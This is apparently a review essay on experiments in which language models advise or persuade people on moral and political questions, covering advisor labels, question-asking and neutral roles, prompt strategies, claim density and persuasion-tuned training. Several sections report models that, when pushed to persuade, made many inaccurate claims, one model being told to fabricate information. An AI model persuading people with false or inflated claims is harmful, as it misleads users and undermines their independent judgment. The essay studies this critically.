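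Comparing the average policy ratings of people who talked to the rule-minded model with those of people who worked alone would directly test whether the conversations changed those ratings. The main article does not report this difference, called the total effect. The total effect could be zero despite an indirect effect of −0.52 if the conversations also raised agreement by another route. One possible route is the leaning towards consequences, which the rule-minded model weakened. The experiments therefore provide evidence of a large change in how people answer the dilemmas they discussed, but the effect on their political views remains uncertain.

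### Telling people that the advisor is a machine

Experiments on claimed identity usually keep the advice the same and change its label. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT's inconsistent moral advice influences users' judgment*, ran an early experiment of this kind within a month of ChatGPT's release. They asked ChatGPT several times whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, and its answers were sometimes in favor and sometimes against. They then showed one of these answers to people who had to judge a trolley dilemma, attributing it either to ChatGPT or to a "moral advisor".

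The advice influenced participants whether it was attributed to a moral advisor or to ChatGPT. In the version where someone must push a stranger off a bridge, 72% judged pushing right when the moral advisor recommended it and 17% when the advisor opposed it, according to a later article by Krügel and colleagues. When the advice was attributed to ChatGPT, the figures were 63% and 25%. The gap was 55 percentage points for the moral advisor and 38 for ChatGPT, a difference that only just missed statistical significance, though the researchers called the influence almost the same. Their 2025 experiment, which also used advice with arguments, again found a wider gap for the moral advisor (57 points against 43). ChatGPT's name may therefore have made the advice less influential.

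The 2023 figures cover only 767 of 1,851 participants because Krügel and colleagues excluded everyone who could not afterwards identify both the advisor and the advice. They had registered this rule in advance, but it probably inflates the effect, since people who ignore advice are more likely to forget it. Participants also misjudged how the advice affected them. Eighty percent said they would have reached the same judgment without it, but the judgments they said they would have reached without advice still differed depending on which advice they had read.

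*People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly* (Landes, Francis and Everett, 2026) used everyday conflicts between self-interest and consideration for others rather than trolley dilemmas, which are unlike anything most people face. In one, someone has promised to sell an old laptop to an uncle for $200 and then finds a buyer online who would pay $300. In the first of three studies, 189 people in Britain read six such dilemmas, each with four sentences of advice. GPT-4o wrote all the advice, which was always selfish or always altruistic, and the researchers attributed it either to ChatGPT or to "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy".

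On a 100-point scale, people who read selfish advice answered about 13 points closer to the selfish option than people who read altruistic advice. The label made no detectable difference to this gap, although participants rated the philosopher as more reliable. But the study could not have detected a moderate difference. Based on the published estimates, the gap could have been up to about 13 points wider or 9 points narrower under one label than under the other, so the label might have mattered almost as much as the advice.

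In *Robots in the moral loop*, Tossell, Kuennen and colleagues (2025) gave people more time to get to know their advisor. For three months, 62 American military cadets worked in simulated command exercises with either a robot or a human assistant. They then faced a war dilemma with five options, ranging from sacrificing all the soldiers to sacrificing all the civilians. After receiving written advice to minimize total deaths, 20 of the 41 cadets with a robot changed their answer, as did 10 of the 21 with a human. With groups this small, the true rates could differ by about 26 percentage points in either direction.

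The cadets then received the opposite advice, to protect civilians. Of the 30 who had changed their answer, 28 changed it again, and 16 of them returned to their original answer. They seem to have followed the latest recommendation rather than formed a settled view. Lyu and colleagues could have tested their claim of internalization in the same way, by having the other model argue with participants at the follow-up.

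Some studies have no human advisor for comparison. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), over 30% of participants completely reversed their judgment of a trolley dilemma after a language model argued against it. No participants received counterarguments from a person, so it is unclear whether having a machine as the source affected the result.

People's trust in an advisor is a poor guide to its influence. In *Trust in artificial moral advisors across cultures* (2026), 6,896 people in 12 countries generally trusted human moral advisors more than AI ones but still tended to adjust their judgments towards the AI's advice, especially when it was deontological. The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* describes research by Myers and Everett in which people trusted machines less when the advice was utilitarian. Yet the two models in Lyu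 and colleagues' first experiment moved people by nearly the same amount, which a study measuring only trust would have missed.

### Whether reasons matter

If the advisor's reputation makes little difference, people may be responding to its reasons. Landes and colleagues tested this in their other two studies, where participants rated a dilemma before and after receiving advice. The researchers told participants they were helping to test a new system called AdviceAI, which was GPT-4o with different instructions.

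In the second study, 490 people first asked AdviceAI for help with problems of their own choosing. It gave half of them useful answers and the rest absurd ones, such as recommending interpretive dance and potted plants to someone whose teammates were not doing their share. Participants rated the absurd version 71 points lower on a 100-point scale. Everyone then received sensible advice about either the laptop or a used car. The researchers' estimates imply the following average changes, where a positive number is a move towards the altruistic option.

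| Earlier answers from AdviceAI | After altruistic advice | After selfish advice |
|---|---|---|
| Useful | +6 | −18 |
| Absurd | +11 | −18 |

The bad track record did not make the advice less persuasive. This result is firmer than the one about labels, because the estimates suggest the absurd version's influence was at most about 5 points weaker, out of a total of 24. The size of the effect is less certain. Landes and colleagues chose these two dilemmas because advice on them had worked in the first study, so the results probably overstate how far people move on everyday questions.

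The article also reports an average absolute change of 18.5 points, which includes moves away from the advice as well as toward it. This figure does not measure persuasion, because it would be above zero even if people only moved the slider carelessly.

In the third study, 663 people received a selfish recommendation with good reasons, no reasons or ridiculous reasons. The version without reasons repeated the facts of the dilemma to match the others in length. The ridiculous version mentioned laptops becoming sentient and squirrels telling fortunes. People moved about 7 points towards the selfish option when AdviceAI gave no reasons, and about 7 points away from it when the reasons were ridiculous. Good reasons were not detectably more persuasive than none. Landes and colleagues conclude that people defer to a recommendation as long as it "seems good enough", and stop only when something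 is obviously wrong with it.

This agrees with Krügel and colleagues' finding that advice to push or not to push the stranger works equally well without an argument. But good reasons may have mattered more in the third study than its conclusion suggests. Judging from its figures, people who got good reasons moved by about 10 points, 3 more than those who got none, and a rough calculation puts the margin of error for that difference at −1 to 7 points. At the upper end, good reasons would double the effect of a bare recommendation.

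Even the condition without reasons included one, because it reminded people that the online buyer would pay $100 more, which is the main argument for breaking the promise. Someone whose judgment shifted after reading it may have reconsidered that argument without deferring to anyone. Deference would be easier to isolate with a dilemma whose best arguments are not obvious from its description, so that a recommendation without reasons actually leaves them out.

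The apparent backfire is also uncertain. Landes and colleagues had not predicted it, and no group rated the dilemma twice without advice. If people tend to become a little more altruistic when they answer again, some of the 7-point move after ridiculous reasons would have happened anyway. The 14-point gap between ridiculous reasons and no reasons does not depend on any such tendency, and it shows that people were at least reading the advice.

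Participants' own accounts again did not match their behaviour. Those who got good reasons were more likely to say the reasons had made them rethink, but their judgements had not shifted detectably more. In all three studies, participants received fixed advice on the dilemmas that counted towards the results and could not argue back. Participants in Lyu and colleagues' experiment could argue with the model, and nobody has yet repeated that experiment with a model that gives verdicts without arguments.

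### Advocate, questioner or informant

Lyu and colleagues' models and AdviceAI all took a side. A model can also act as a Socratic questioner, which probes a person's reasons without offering a view, or as a neutral informant, which sets out the considerations on each side. There seems to be no published experiment that randomly assigns people to models in these roles on an ethical question and keeps everything else the same.

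In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 83 people to discuss a social issue with a chatbot that opposed their views, supported them or stayed balanced. Participants then discussed the issue with another person. Those who had faced the opposing chatbot were the most likely to change their opinion, although they trusted the chatbot less.

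The three chatbots differed in both the side they took and how they behaved. The supportive one gave people no reason to change their minds, so it was unlikely to match the opposing one on opinion change. The opinion changes also happened during the conversation with another person, who may have contributed to them. With about 28 people in each group, the experiment could detect only large differences. It did not include a Socratic chatbot, which would have challenged people without taking the other side.

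A model that takes no side can still have an effect. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) asked 200 American adults to write advice for people facing real dilemmas and to fill in a questionnaire about their values. In the second of three rounds, some participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. The researchers had told each model to act as a thinking partner and not to promote values, recommend an action or settle the dilemma. The other participants read a fixed list of considerations that the same models had generated.

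Participants who had talked with a model gave more weight to personal interests, relative to social ones, than those who had read the list. The difference was 0.37 to 0.51 SD, depending on the model, and came mainly from self-enhancement values. It had almost disappeared by the next dilemma, which participants handled without a model. Rahman and colleagues did not vary the role, so they cannot say whether a thinking partner has more or less influence than an advocate. The groups also differed in what they read and whether they could reply. Still, researchers should not assume that a neutral conversation leaves people's priorities unchanged, even when the model's instructions rule out persuasion.

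In the bachelor's thesis *Can AI Make a "Thinking Partner" for Young Adults* (Delft University of Technology), Ekşi (2026) compared three roles using simulated participants. Llama 3.1, a small model with eight billion parameters, played 159 young adults. Each discussed the statement "Individual lifestyle changes are a meaningful and necessary part of addressing climate change" for five exchanges with another copy of the model, which acted as a Socratic questioner, a neutral informant or a "steelman" that presented the strongest case against the young adult's position. Ekşi balanced the characters' education, openness, confidence and starting opinions across the roles.

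| Role | Usable simulated participants | Average change on a seven-point scale | SD of the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steelman | 52 | −0.42 | 1.47 |
| Socratic questioner | 51 | +1.06 | 0.79 |
| Neutral informant | 52 | +1.37 | 1.10 |

A positive number means more agreement with the statement. The thesis suggests that the steelman "may provoke resistance rather than persuasion", but the numbers do not support this. If most of the characters began by agreeing with the statement, the steelman argued against it, and successful persuasion would produce a negative number. The averages also mix characters who started on different sides. If the steelman lowered supporters' agreement and raised opponents', the changes would partly cancel out, which may be why the average is so close to zero. Counting each change as movement towards or away from the model's arguments would have avoided the problem.

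The neutral informant produced the largest average change, which is odd because Ekşi intended that role as a baseline. The simulated participants may have become more positive simply by talking about the statement for five rounds. The study could have tested this by including a group that answered twice without a conversation.

### Social profiles and simulated participants

Most research on social profiles also has no human participants. In *Synthetic Socratic Debates*, Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) created 500 profiles that combined age, gender, country, social class, political ideology and personality, and gave them to four large models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models judged 131 disputes between people in close relationships, taken from a Reddit forum where users ask whether they are in the wrong. Each model rated who was to blame on a scale from 1 (the person who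 wrote the post) to 5 (the others). Two copies of a model whose profiles had led them to disagree then debated for up to five rounds and gave a new rating after each turn.

Political ideology and personality affected the ratings most. Profiles with libertarian politics or an open personality reached agreement more often, while authoritarian profiles argued for longer and agreed less often. The article describes some of these profiles as more persuasive, but a debate also ends in agreement when the copy with the open personality gives way. Liu and colleagues note that profiles with high agreement rates tended to be easier to persuade.

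Their results also show that a model without a profile is not neutral. The researchers had chosen disputes that evenly split human raters, whose average was 3, but GPT-4o without a profile averaged 2.86, slightly on the side of blaming the author. A model's default can also change. *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* reports that ChatGPT's advice on two famous dilemmas became more utilitarian from one version to the next, without anyone assigning it a framework. An experiment that compares a utilitarian persona with an unmodified model could therefore find a smaller difference with a newer version, even if the persona's instructions stayed the same.

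Neither Ekşi's experiment nor the debates measure human persuasion. Ruth, whose rating moved from 40 to 52, had some view of euthanasia before anyone asked, whereas a simulated participant's second rating is text the model generates to fit a character description and a transcript. Models also tend to be sycophantic, moving towards the view the other party has expressed. Ekşi suggests that this is why the simulated young adults gave every role nearly the same high trust score, between 4.1 and 4.2 out of 5.

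Simulated participants also vary too little. In the Delft experiment, the role explained 32% of the variation in opinion change, far more than is usual in research with people, and Ekşi attributes this to formulaic answers. Adding more characters doesn't solve the problem, because 155 characters played by one model resemble a single respondent answering 155 times. A significance test that treats them as separate people will make the result look more certain than it is.

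Liu and colleagues point out that many of their findings, such as the harsher judgments from authoritarian profiles, match research on human psychology. This match is weak support for the findings, because the models learned from text that describes how such people are supposed to think, and a stereotype would produce the same match. The results also depend on the model and the wording. Qwen3 often blamed the other party, while the other three models consistently blamed the author. When the researchers reversed the order of the two people's actions in the question, Llama 4's average rating moved from 2.71, a tendency to blame the author, to 3.05, a neutral position.

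Simulations are more useful for finding faults in an experiment before real people take part. Researchers can check whether a Socratic model asks questions or starts arguing, and whether the questionnaire works. In the Delft experiment, 121 of the 477 expected written answers were missing. Ekşi presents the thesis as a pilot for a study with human participants, which would need ethics approval and has not yet taken place.

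## What the prompt tells the model to do

A system prompt can set both a goal and a strategy. The goal may be to persuade a participant that euthanasia is acceptable, to inform them about it, or simply to discuss it, and the strategy may be to cite evidence or to appeal to the participant's values. If researchers compare "argue for euthanasia using statistics" with "discuss euthanasia", they can't tell whether the statistics mattered or whether any attempt at persuasion would have worked as well. The most useful experiments vary either the goal or the strategy while holding the other constant, and nearly all of them are about political issues.

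### Eight strategies for one goal

The 2025 political experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues gave every persuading model the same goal, which was to win the participant over to a stance the researchers had fixed in advance. The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 with 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 issues. For each conversation, software picked one of eight strategies at random. The last column of the table gives invented examples for Ruth.

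| Strategy | What the prompt asked for | What Ruth might read |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Plenty of facts and evidence | Figures on who requests euthanasia and why |
| Deep canvassing | Drawing out the person's views before arguing | A question about a death in her family |
| Storytelling | Personal experiences and compelling narratives | An account of one patient's last weeks |
| Norms | Signs that other people agree, especially similar ones | The share of people her age who approve |
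| Moral reframing | Linking the stance to the person's core values | An appeal to mercy, if she values compassion |
| Debate | Techniques taken from debates in the British Parliament | A point-by-point rebuttal |
| Mega | Any or none of the strategies above, as the model sees fit | A mixture |
| Plain instruction | Only to be as persuasive as possible | Whatever the model comes up with |

The information prompt had the largest average effect, at 10.60 percentage points (pp), compared with 8.34 pp for the plain instruction. The second-best prompt beat the plain instruction by 1.37 pp. Moral reframing and deep canvassing did significantly worse than the plain instruction, although both have a good record when humans use them.

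These comparisons are between persuasive conversations, so a strategy can persuade less than the plain instruction and still change many minds. The plain instruction is also a high baseline, because a model that chooses its own approach will usually cite some facts anyway, and the information prompt only makes it cite more.

### Claim density

Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the result to claim density, the number of fact-checkable statements the model makes in a conversation. "Most patients who request euthanasia have cancer" counts as one, whether or not it is true, but "Nobody should have to suffer against their will" does not. They had GPT-4o count the claims in about 91,000 conversations. On a sample of 198 messages, its counts correlated at 0.87 with those of two professional fact-checkers.

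The strategies that produced more claims also persuaded more, by about 0.30 percentage points for each additional claim. At that rate, seven or eight extra claims per conversation would account for the information prompt's advantage. Some models added far more. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o, for example, made over 25 claims per conversation with the information prompt and fewer than 10 with the other prompts.

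This evidence is weaker than it looks because Hackenburg and colleagues randomised the strategies, not the number of claims. A prompt that asks for evidence may also change the model's tone and the kind of argument it makes. With only eight strategies to compare, their estimate of the correlation between the number of claims and persuasion is very uncertain (0.77, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.99).

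Another of their results suggests that claim density only partly explains persuasion. A training method described below made open models more persuasive by 2.32 pp but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 pp per claim, those claims would account for about 0.35 pp, so most of the gain must have come from something else. The researchers estimate that claim density explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions, and 75% among models that had received their developers' full training.

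### Persuasive claims and accurate claims

The information prompt also made some models less accurate. Hackenburg and colleagues had a version of GPT-4o with web search rate 466,769 claims from 0 to 100 and counted a claim as accurate if it scored above 50. Overall, 81% of claims met this threshold. For the March 2025 GPT-4o, the share was 62% with the information prompt and 78% with the other prompts. For GPT-4.5 in the second experiment, it was 56% with the information prompt and 70% with the others.

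The false claims seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims rather than what persuaded people. When the researchers told one large model to use fabricated information, it became slightly less accurate but not detectably more persuasive. Across all conditions, inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims.

In *Language models are persuasive*, Stafford takes two large studies of AI persuasion as good news for human rationality, because "the crucial ingredient to persuasion is evidence and argument". The experiments support only the weaker conclusion that people respond to what looks like evidence. Participants can rarely check a statistic during a nine-minute chat, and nothing in these results suggests that they discounted the false ones. If a study of euthanasia uses an information prompt, part of its measured effect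 may therefore come from claims that participants would reject if they knew they were false. Fact-checking the transcripts would show how large this problem is.

### Prompting compared with training and scale

Hackenburg and colleagues also tried to make the models more persuasive through post-training, in which developers adjust a model's behaviour after its initial training on a huge body of text. They used two methods. In one, they trained the model to imitate about 9,000 highly persuasive conversations from the first experiment. In the other, they trained a separate reward model to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. The persuading model drafted at least 12 replies at every turn, and the participant saw the one with the highest predicted effect.

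Imitation made no detectable difference. The table gives the other gains, together with the effect that each one adds to.

| Change | Gain | Effect without the change |
|---|---|---|
| Information prompt instead of the plain instruction | 2.3 pp | 8.3 pp |
| Reward model added to open models | 2.3 pp | 7.3 pp |
| Reward model added to models with their developers' post-training | 0.6 pp | 9.8 pp |
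| March 2025 version of GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | 3.5 pp | 8.6 pp |
| Ten times as much computing power in the initial training | 1.6 pp | 10.6 pp |

The figure for computing power comes from a line fitted across models of very different sizes. Among models post-trained by their developers, the researchers found no reliable link between size and persuasion, perhaps because each company trains its models differently.

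The largest gain in the table was between two versions of GPT-4o. They were probably about the same size, so the difference most likely came from OpenAI's post-training. A research team may not notice such a change, since both versions have the same name. Two studies of euthanasia could use the same prompt and nominally the same model, and still measure effects that differ by more than the information prompt adds.

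The average effect was 15.9 percentage points for the combinations of model, prompt and training that Hackenburg and colleagues selected as most persuasive, compared with 9.4 points across all conditions. Conversations using those combinations contained about 22 claims each, and about 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

### The same prompt with newer models

The advantage of the information prompt may not hold for other models. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) used the same prompt in two experiments with 19,145 Americans. The models argued about a $15 minimum wage or reduced college fees for illegal immigrants. The table shows how much each conversation raised the share of people who took the model's side, compared with people who had no conversation.

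| Model | Date | Plain instruction | Information prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | August 2025 | 17.1 points | 12.7 points |
| GPT-5 | November 2025 | 20.4 points | 11.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | August 2025 | 18.5 points | 19.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | November 2025 | 17.4 points | 20.3 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | August 2025 | 16.4 points | 18.2 points |
| Gemini 3 | November 2025 | 15.9 points | 13.6 points |
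| Grok 4 | August 2025 | 14.8 points | 15.6 points |
| Grok 4 | November 2025 | 10.4 points | 13.7 points |

Averaged over all models, the information prompt did no better than the plain instruction. Chen and colleagues conclude that it helps Claude and Grok but harms GPT. The evidence is stronger for the harm to GPT. GPT-4.1 dropped by 4.4 points, with a margin of error of roughly 3 points, and GPT-5 dropped further, though that estimate is much less precise. The gains for Claude and Grok are all small enough to be due to chance.

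To look for a reason, Chen and colleagues had a model rate 4,790 conversations for ten features. Models given the plain instruction appealed more to moral values and cited fewer sources and numbers. GPT-5 with the plain instruction also unusually often urged people to act, for example by calling a state representative. Opinions changed more in conversations with such calls to action, but the use of sources and numbers was not linked to opinion change.

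But the researchers did not randomise these features, so the causation could run the other way. A model has more reason to suggest calling a representative once someone has started to agree with it, and more reason to rebut someone who keeps disagreeing. The lack of a link with numbers is harder to explain this way, and it is evidence against claim density as a general explanation of persuasion. However, the first British petition experiment supports the original result, because the prompt to give information raised support more than other prompts did.

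The studies used different models and covered different numbers of issues. Chen and colleagues covered two issues that Americans have argued about for years, and many participants may already have heard the main facts. The 707 British issues included many that get less attention, where new information could change people's opinions more. This is a guess, but researchers could test it by asking people beforehand how much they know about an issue.

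### Moral matching

One experiment seems to contradict the poor result for moral reframing. For *Can AI Help Reduce Prejudice?* (2026), Crabtree, Holbein and colleagues recruited American adults in November 2024 and gave them the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which measures how much weight a person gives to care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. They then randomly assigned 2,877 people to either about six exchanges with GPT-4o on transgender rights or no conversation. The prompt included each person's answers and told the model to argue for transgender rights by appealing to the values that person cared about most. It also used the structure of deep canvassing, so it combined the two strategies that did worst in the British experiments.

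The conversations raised support by 0.09 to 0.29 SD, depending on the measure and the statistical method, and raised warmth towards transgender people by 4 to 5 points on a 100-point scale. Crabtree and colleagues attribute part of this effect to moral matching, the fit between the values the model invoked and those the participant held.

Much of the apparent conflict comes from the different comparison groups. Crabtree and colleagues compared their conversations with no conversation, while Hackenburg and colleagues compared moral reframing with another attempt at persuasion. Both results can be true if moral reframing persuades people, but less than the plain instruction does. In the first session of Crabtree and colleagues' study, 12.2% of the conversation group dropped out, compared with 1.5% of the comparison group, probably because only the conversation group had a conversation to get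 through. Under worst-case assumptions about who left, only the effect on people's stated willingness to act, such as by signing a petition, stays above zero.

The topic could matter too. An appeal to fairness may affect how warmly people feel towards a group more than it affects their opinion on rail fares. This can't be determined from the two studies, because they had no questions in common.

The claim about matching has a more basic weakness because the study did not randomise matching. Everyone in the conversation group received the version meant to match their values, so the experiment cannot show what a mismatched or generic version would have done. Crabtree and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on differences within the conversation group. A second model scored which values GPT-4o had emphasised in each chat. When the two values GPT-4o emphasised most were also the participant's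 top two, warmth afterwards was about 4.8 points higher than when neither matched, after adjustment for starting warmth, ideology and other characteristics.

By the same scores, GPT-4o adapted rather little. It stressed fairness most in roughly nine out of ten chats, whatever the participant's priorities, so a good match depended largely on who the participant was. People who cared most about fairness and care got a matching conversation almost automatically, and people who cared most about loyalty or purity usually did not. If the first group is easier to persuade about transgender rights, matched conversations would appear to work better even if matching had no effect. People who scored high on loyalty, authority or purity did change their policy attitudes less, which is some sign of this. The researchers adjusted for participants' scores on care and fairness, which helps but can't replace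 randomising the message.

The low score for moral reframing in the British study reflects the effect of prompting a model to use it, and a model that did it well might score higher. GPT-4o stresses fairness with almost everyone, which suggests that it does moral reframing badly. The British models may have had similar trouble, since they had no questionnaire to work from and had to guess what each person valued. Hackenburg and colleagues limit their conclusion about psychological strategies to how "current AI" implements them.

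A cleaner experiment would have every participant discuss transgender rights with the model, and would randomly give the model either that person's moral profile or someone else's. The researchers could then check the transcripts to see whether the model had followed the profile. They should also count factual claims, because the moral appeals in the original experiment came with many. In one published example, the model supported its appeal to authority by listing medical organisations that have issued guidelines on transgender healthcare.

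### Changing the goal

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, varied the goal and kept the models the same. They first measured which side various models tend to take on gun control, immigration, policing and taxes. Then 1,523 Americans considered one proposal on each topic. Before answering some of the questions, they had a three-minute chat with a model that leaned to one side. The researchers prompted the model to argue for that side in some chats, and only to stay on topic and behave naturally in others. The study also included a balanced model that presented both sides, and a condition with no conversation.

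Aldahoul and colleagues found that models that argued a side shifted people's answers by 10.6 percentage points more than the same models behaving naturally. This figure combines movement in both directions because they compared people who talked with a conservative-leaning model with people who talked with a liberal-leaning one. Conversations with the models behaving naturally had no detectable effect (−0.2 points), and the results for the balanced model were close to those for no conversation.

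The prompts that told a model to argue both assigned it a side and asked it to win people over. Siahkamari, Nguyen and MacNeil (2026), in *To Manipulate or Not*, separated the two in debates about the causes of climate change. They always assigned one model a stance but told it to persuade in only some of the debates. The instruction to persuade did not reliably increase the model's influence. Taking a side may therefore matter more than trying to persuade, but the other party in these debates was also a language model, so the experiment needs repeating with people.

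### Influence without an instruction to persuade

*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) found that models can influence people's views without being told to, in contrast to the null result for natural conversations. In the study, 4,088 Americans rated policy proposals from a set of 65, on topics such as taxes, voting, energy and how chatbots should behave. Three-quarters then discussed their topic with one of six models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. These models acted as discussion partners and had no instruction to persuade. The other participants chatted with a model about travel. Everyone then rated the proposals again.

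The researchers compared the resulting shifts with those from deliberative polls on the same proposals. In a deliberative poll, a representative sample of citizens reads balanced briefing material, discusses it in small groups, questions competing experts and answers the same survey before and after. Support for a proposal tended to move in the same direction after the chats as it had in the polls. The travel group showed no such pattern. The average shifts after the chats were modest compared with those from models instructed to persuade.

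About 44% of participants said the conversation had changed their views. Individual ratings moved by an average of 0.94 points on a 0–10 scale for the general political proposals and 1.30 points for those about chatbots. Those averages count movement in either direction, so careless answering would inflate them. The agreement with the polls is better evidence of real influence, because careless answers would not match what citizens concluded after hearing from experts.

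Hewitt and colleagues attribute the shifts to discussing the issue with the model rather than to merely thinking about it. But their comparison group chatted about travel, which doesn't control for time spent thinking about the issue, so the comparison can't rule out that explanation. If people who think hard about a proposal tend to move the way the polls did, some of the effect would appear even if the model contributed nothing.

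This study's findings may be compatible with those of Aldahoul and colleagues, who pooled eight proposals and tested for movement towards the side each model usually takes. If natural conversations raised support for some conservative proposals and lowered it for others, the changes would cancel out. Their participants also gave a single yes-or-no answer after three minutes, while Hewitt and colleagues found shifts on an 11-point scale after ten. A small shift on such a scale often leaves a yes-or-no answer unchanged.

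### What a "neutral" chatbot subtracts

A neutral discussion of the same question works best as a comparison group if the neutral model doesn't push people in one direction. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations, compares people who had no conversation with people who talked to one of three versions of a model. Two versions took opposite positions, labelled "too far" and "not far enough", and the third was non-directive. The non-directive version moved opinion in the same direction as the "not far enough" version did.

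| Version of the model | Shift compared with no conversation | Shift compared with the non-directive model |
|---|---|---|
| "Not far enough" | −0.96 | −0.59 |
| "Too far" | +0.38 | +0.75 |
| Non-directive | −0.37 | 0 |

The middle column gives the published estimates, in points on the study's opinion scale, and the last column gives those estimates minus the non-directive shift. Compared with no conversation, the "not far enough" model had two and a half times as much influence as its opponent. Its opponent had slightly more influence when both were compared with the non-directive model, but that gap is well within the margin of error. Researchers who used only one of these comparison groups could reach the wrong conclusion about which side's arguments work better.

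A neutral chatbot may also change how far apart people's opinions are without changing the average, and a comparison of averages would miss this. In the study by Hewitt and colleagues, the spread of opinions grew by about 0.1 points after the conversations, whereas deliberative polls had reduced it. The growth was not clearly larger than in the travel group (p = 0.07), so it may partly result from people answering twice.

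Researchers can take steps to make a supposedly neutral model more neutral. Rahman and colleagues began every conversation with the same fixed message, so that the model would not start by responding to the participant's leaning. Their "thinking partner" models still shifted people's priorities. Aldahoul and colleagues told their balanced model to present both sides and found no detectable effect. But presenting both sides still requires choosing which arguments to include, and their margin of error does not rule out a modest effect. The safest design includes one group that has a neutral conversation and another that has none. Comparing the two shows how far the neutral chatbot moved people, and readers can judge the persuasive model against either group.

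### Facts and moral disagreement

The British results invite a forecast for ethical questions, that a model will persuade people better if its prompt tells it to supply facts. This is reasonable when someone's moral view depends on a factual premise. Ruth might reason like this:

1. It is wrong for a doctor to end a patient's life if the request comes from pressure or treatable depression.
2. Most requests for euthanasia come from pressure or treatable depression.
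3. So it is usually wrong for a doctor to end a patient's life on request.

Evidence about why patients ask for euthanasia is directly relevant to the second step. If the model convinces Ruth that this step is false, she loses this reason for her conclusion. Some of the 707 political issues probably involve disagreements of this kind, which would help explain why information was so persuasive.

Sam believes that it is always wrong to kill an innocent person intentionally. He may accept every statistic the model offers and still mark 0, because none of them bears on his principle. No experiment has yet tested the information prompt on people who agree about the facts of an ethical question and differ only in their values. The prompt could even backfire with such people. Models given the information prompt made fewer moral appeals in the experiments by Chen and colleagues, and Sam's view is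 one that only moral arguments address.

However, facts may persuade people even when they are logically irrelevant. A long run of confident claims can make a model seem knowledgeable, and Sam might then defer to it on the moral question too. This is a serious possibility, because participants in the moral advice experiments by Krügel and colleagues and by Landes and colleagues followed bare recommendations about as readily as reasoned ones. The amount that the British participants said they had learned also correlated with persuasion, but people can feel that they have learned something from a false or irrelevant claim.

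Researchers could separate these explanations with dilemmas that state all the relevant facts, such as the one about pushing a stranger off a bridge. If the information prompt still persuaded people more than the plain instruction did on these dilemmas, its advantage would have to come from something other than correcting factual premises. Researchers could begin without recruiting anyone by using the data Hackenburg and colleagues have published. They could sort the 707 issues by how much each dispute depends on facts and check whether the information prompt has a smaller advantage on issues that are mainly about values.

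Claim density measures only checkable facts, so a study of ethical persuasion should also count the distinct reasons a model gives. For example, a model might point out to Sam that doctors already give dying patients painkillers that they know may shorten life, and ask why that differs from euthanasia. A fact-checker would count the claim about painkillers but not the question, although the question is what challenges Sam's principle.

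## Conversation length: turns, words and claims

Researchers can measure the length of a persuasive conversation in turns, minutes, words or claims. A turn is usually one message from the participant and the model's reply. Minutes include reading, typing and waiting. A word count can cover each message or the whole conversation, and a claim count covers only fact-checkable statements. Two conversations can be equally long by one measure and very different by another. In six turns, Ruth would read 300 words about euthanasia from a chatbot that writes 50 words at a time, but 1,800 from one that writes 300 at a time.

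Turns can be counted in more than one way. Jiang and colleagues define a human turn as two consecutive messages from the participant with the model's reply in between. They count the opinions that participants wrote before and after the chat as messages, so a chat with five exchanges has seven participant messages and six human turns.

The table compares four experiments. In one, *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), a model argued against a conspiracy theory that the participant believed. The figures for *AI out-persuades expert humans* are medians, and the rest are averages.

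| Study | Topic | Turns | Minutes | Minutes per turn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) | Policy | 7 | 9 | 1.3 |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans* | Policy | 6 | 14 | 2.3 |
| *The AI's Poker Face* | Feminism (spoken) | 16 | 10.4 | 0.7 |
| *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs* | Conspiracy theories | 3 | 8.4 | 2.8 |

The spoken conversations about feminism lasted about as many minutes as the 2025 policy conversations but had more than twice as many turns, partly because the researchers limited how much the model could say at once. The spoken conversations contained about 1,310 words in total, while the model's side alone came to about 1,900 in *AI out-persuades expert humans*.

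Researchers' own descriptions of conversation length are not very informative. Teng and colleagues call their conversations "brief", but each participant had eight of them. In the first experiment by Lyu and colleagues, the discussion of each dilemma was short, but the 20 discussions together gave participants a long exposure to one moral framework.

### Conversation compared with a written message

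If the back-and-forth of a conversation helps to persuade people, a chatbot should change more minds than a written message with the same content. In their 2025 political experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some participants a 200-word persuasive message instead of a conversation. GPT-4o moved opinion 2.94 pp (41%) more in conversation than in writing, and GPT-4.5 moved it 3.60 pp (52%) more. By these figures, the written messages moved opinion by about 7 pp, roughly two-thirds of the conversations' effect.

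The conversations let the model answer objections, but they also took longer and almost certainly contained more text. Even at 50 words a reply, seven replies come to 350 words. The extra 3 percentage points may come from the additional arguments rather than the exchange itself. Researchers could separate the two by having a second group read the replies the model wrote to the first. Both groups would read the same amount, but only the first would get answers to its own objections.

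Two smaller experiments found no detectable advantage for conversation. In *Can (A)I Change Your Mind?*, Havin and Kleinman (2025) asked 200 Hebrew speakers five yes-or-no policy questions, such as whether to tax food high in saturated fat. Participants then either read a paragraph on each question or discussed all five on the messaging app Telegram, with either GPT-4 or a human as the writer or chat partner (50 people per group). They changed 18.4% of their answers after reading GPT-4's paragraphs and 19.2% after chatting with a GPT-4 bot. The figures were 21.2% for paragraphs written by humans and 23.6% for chats with humans.

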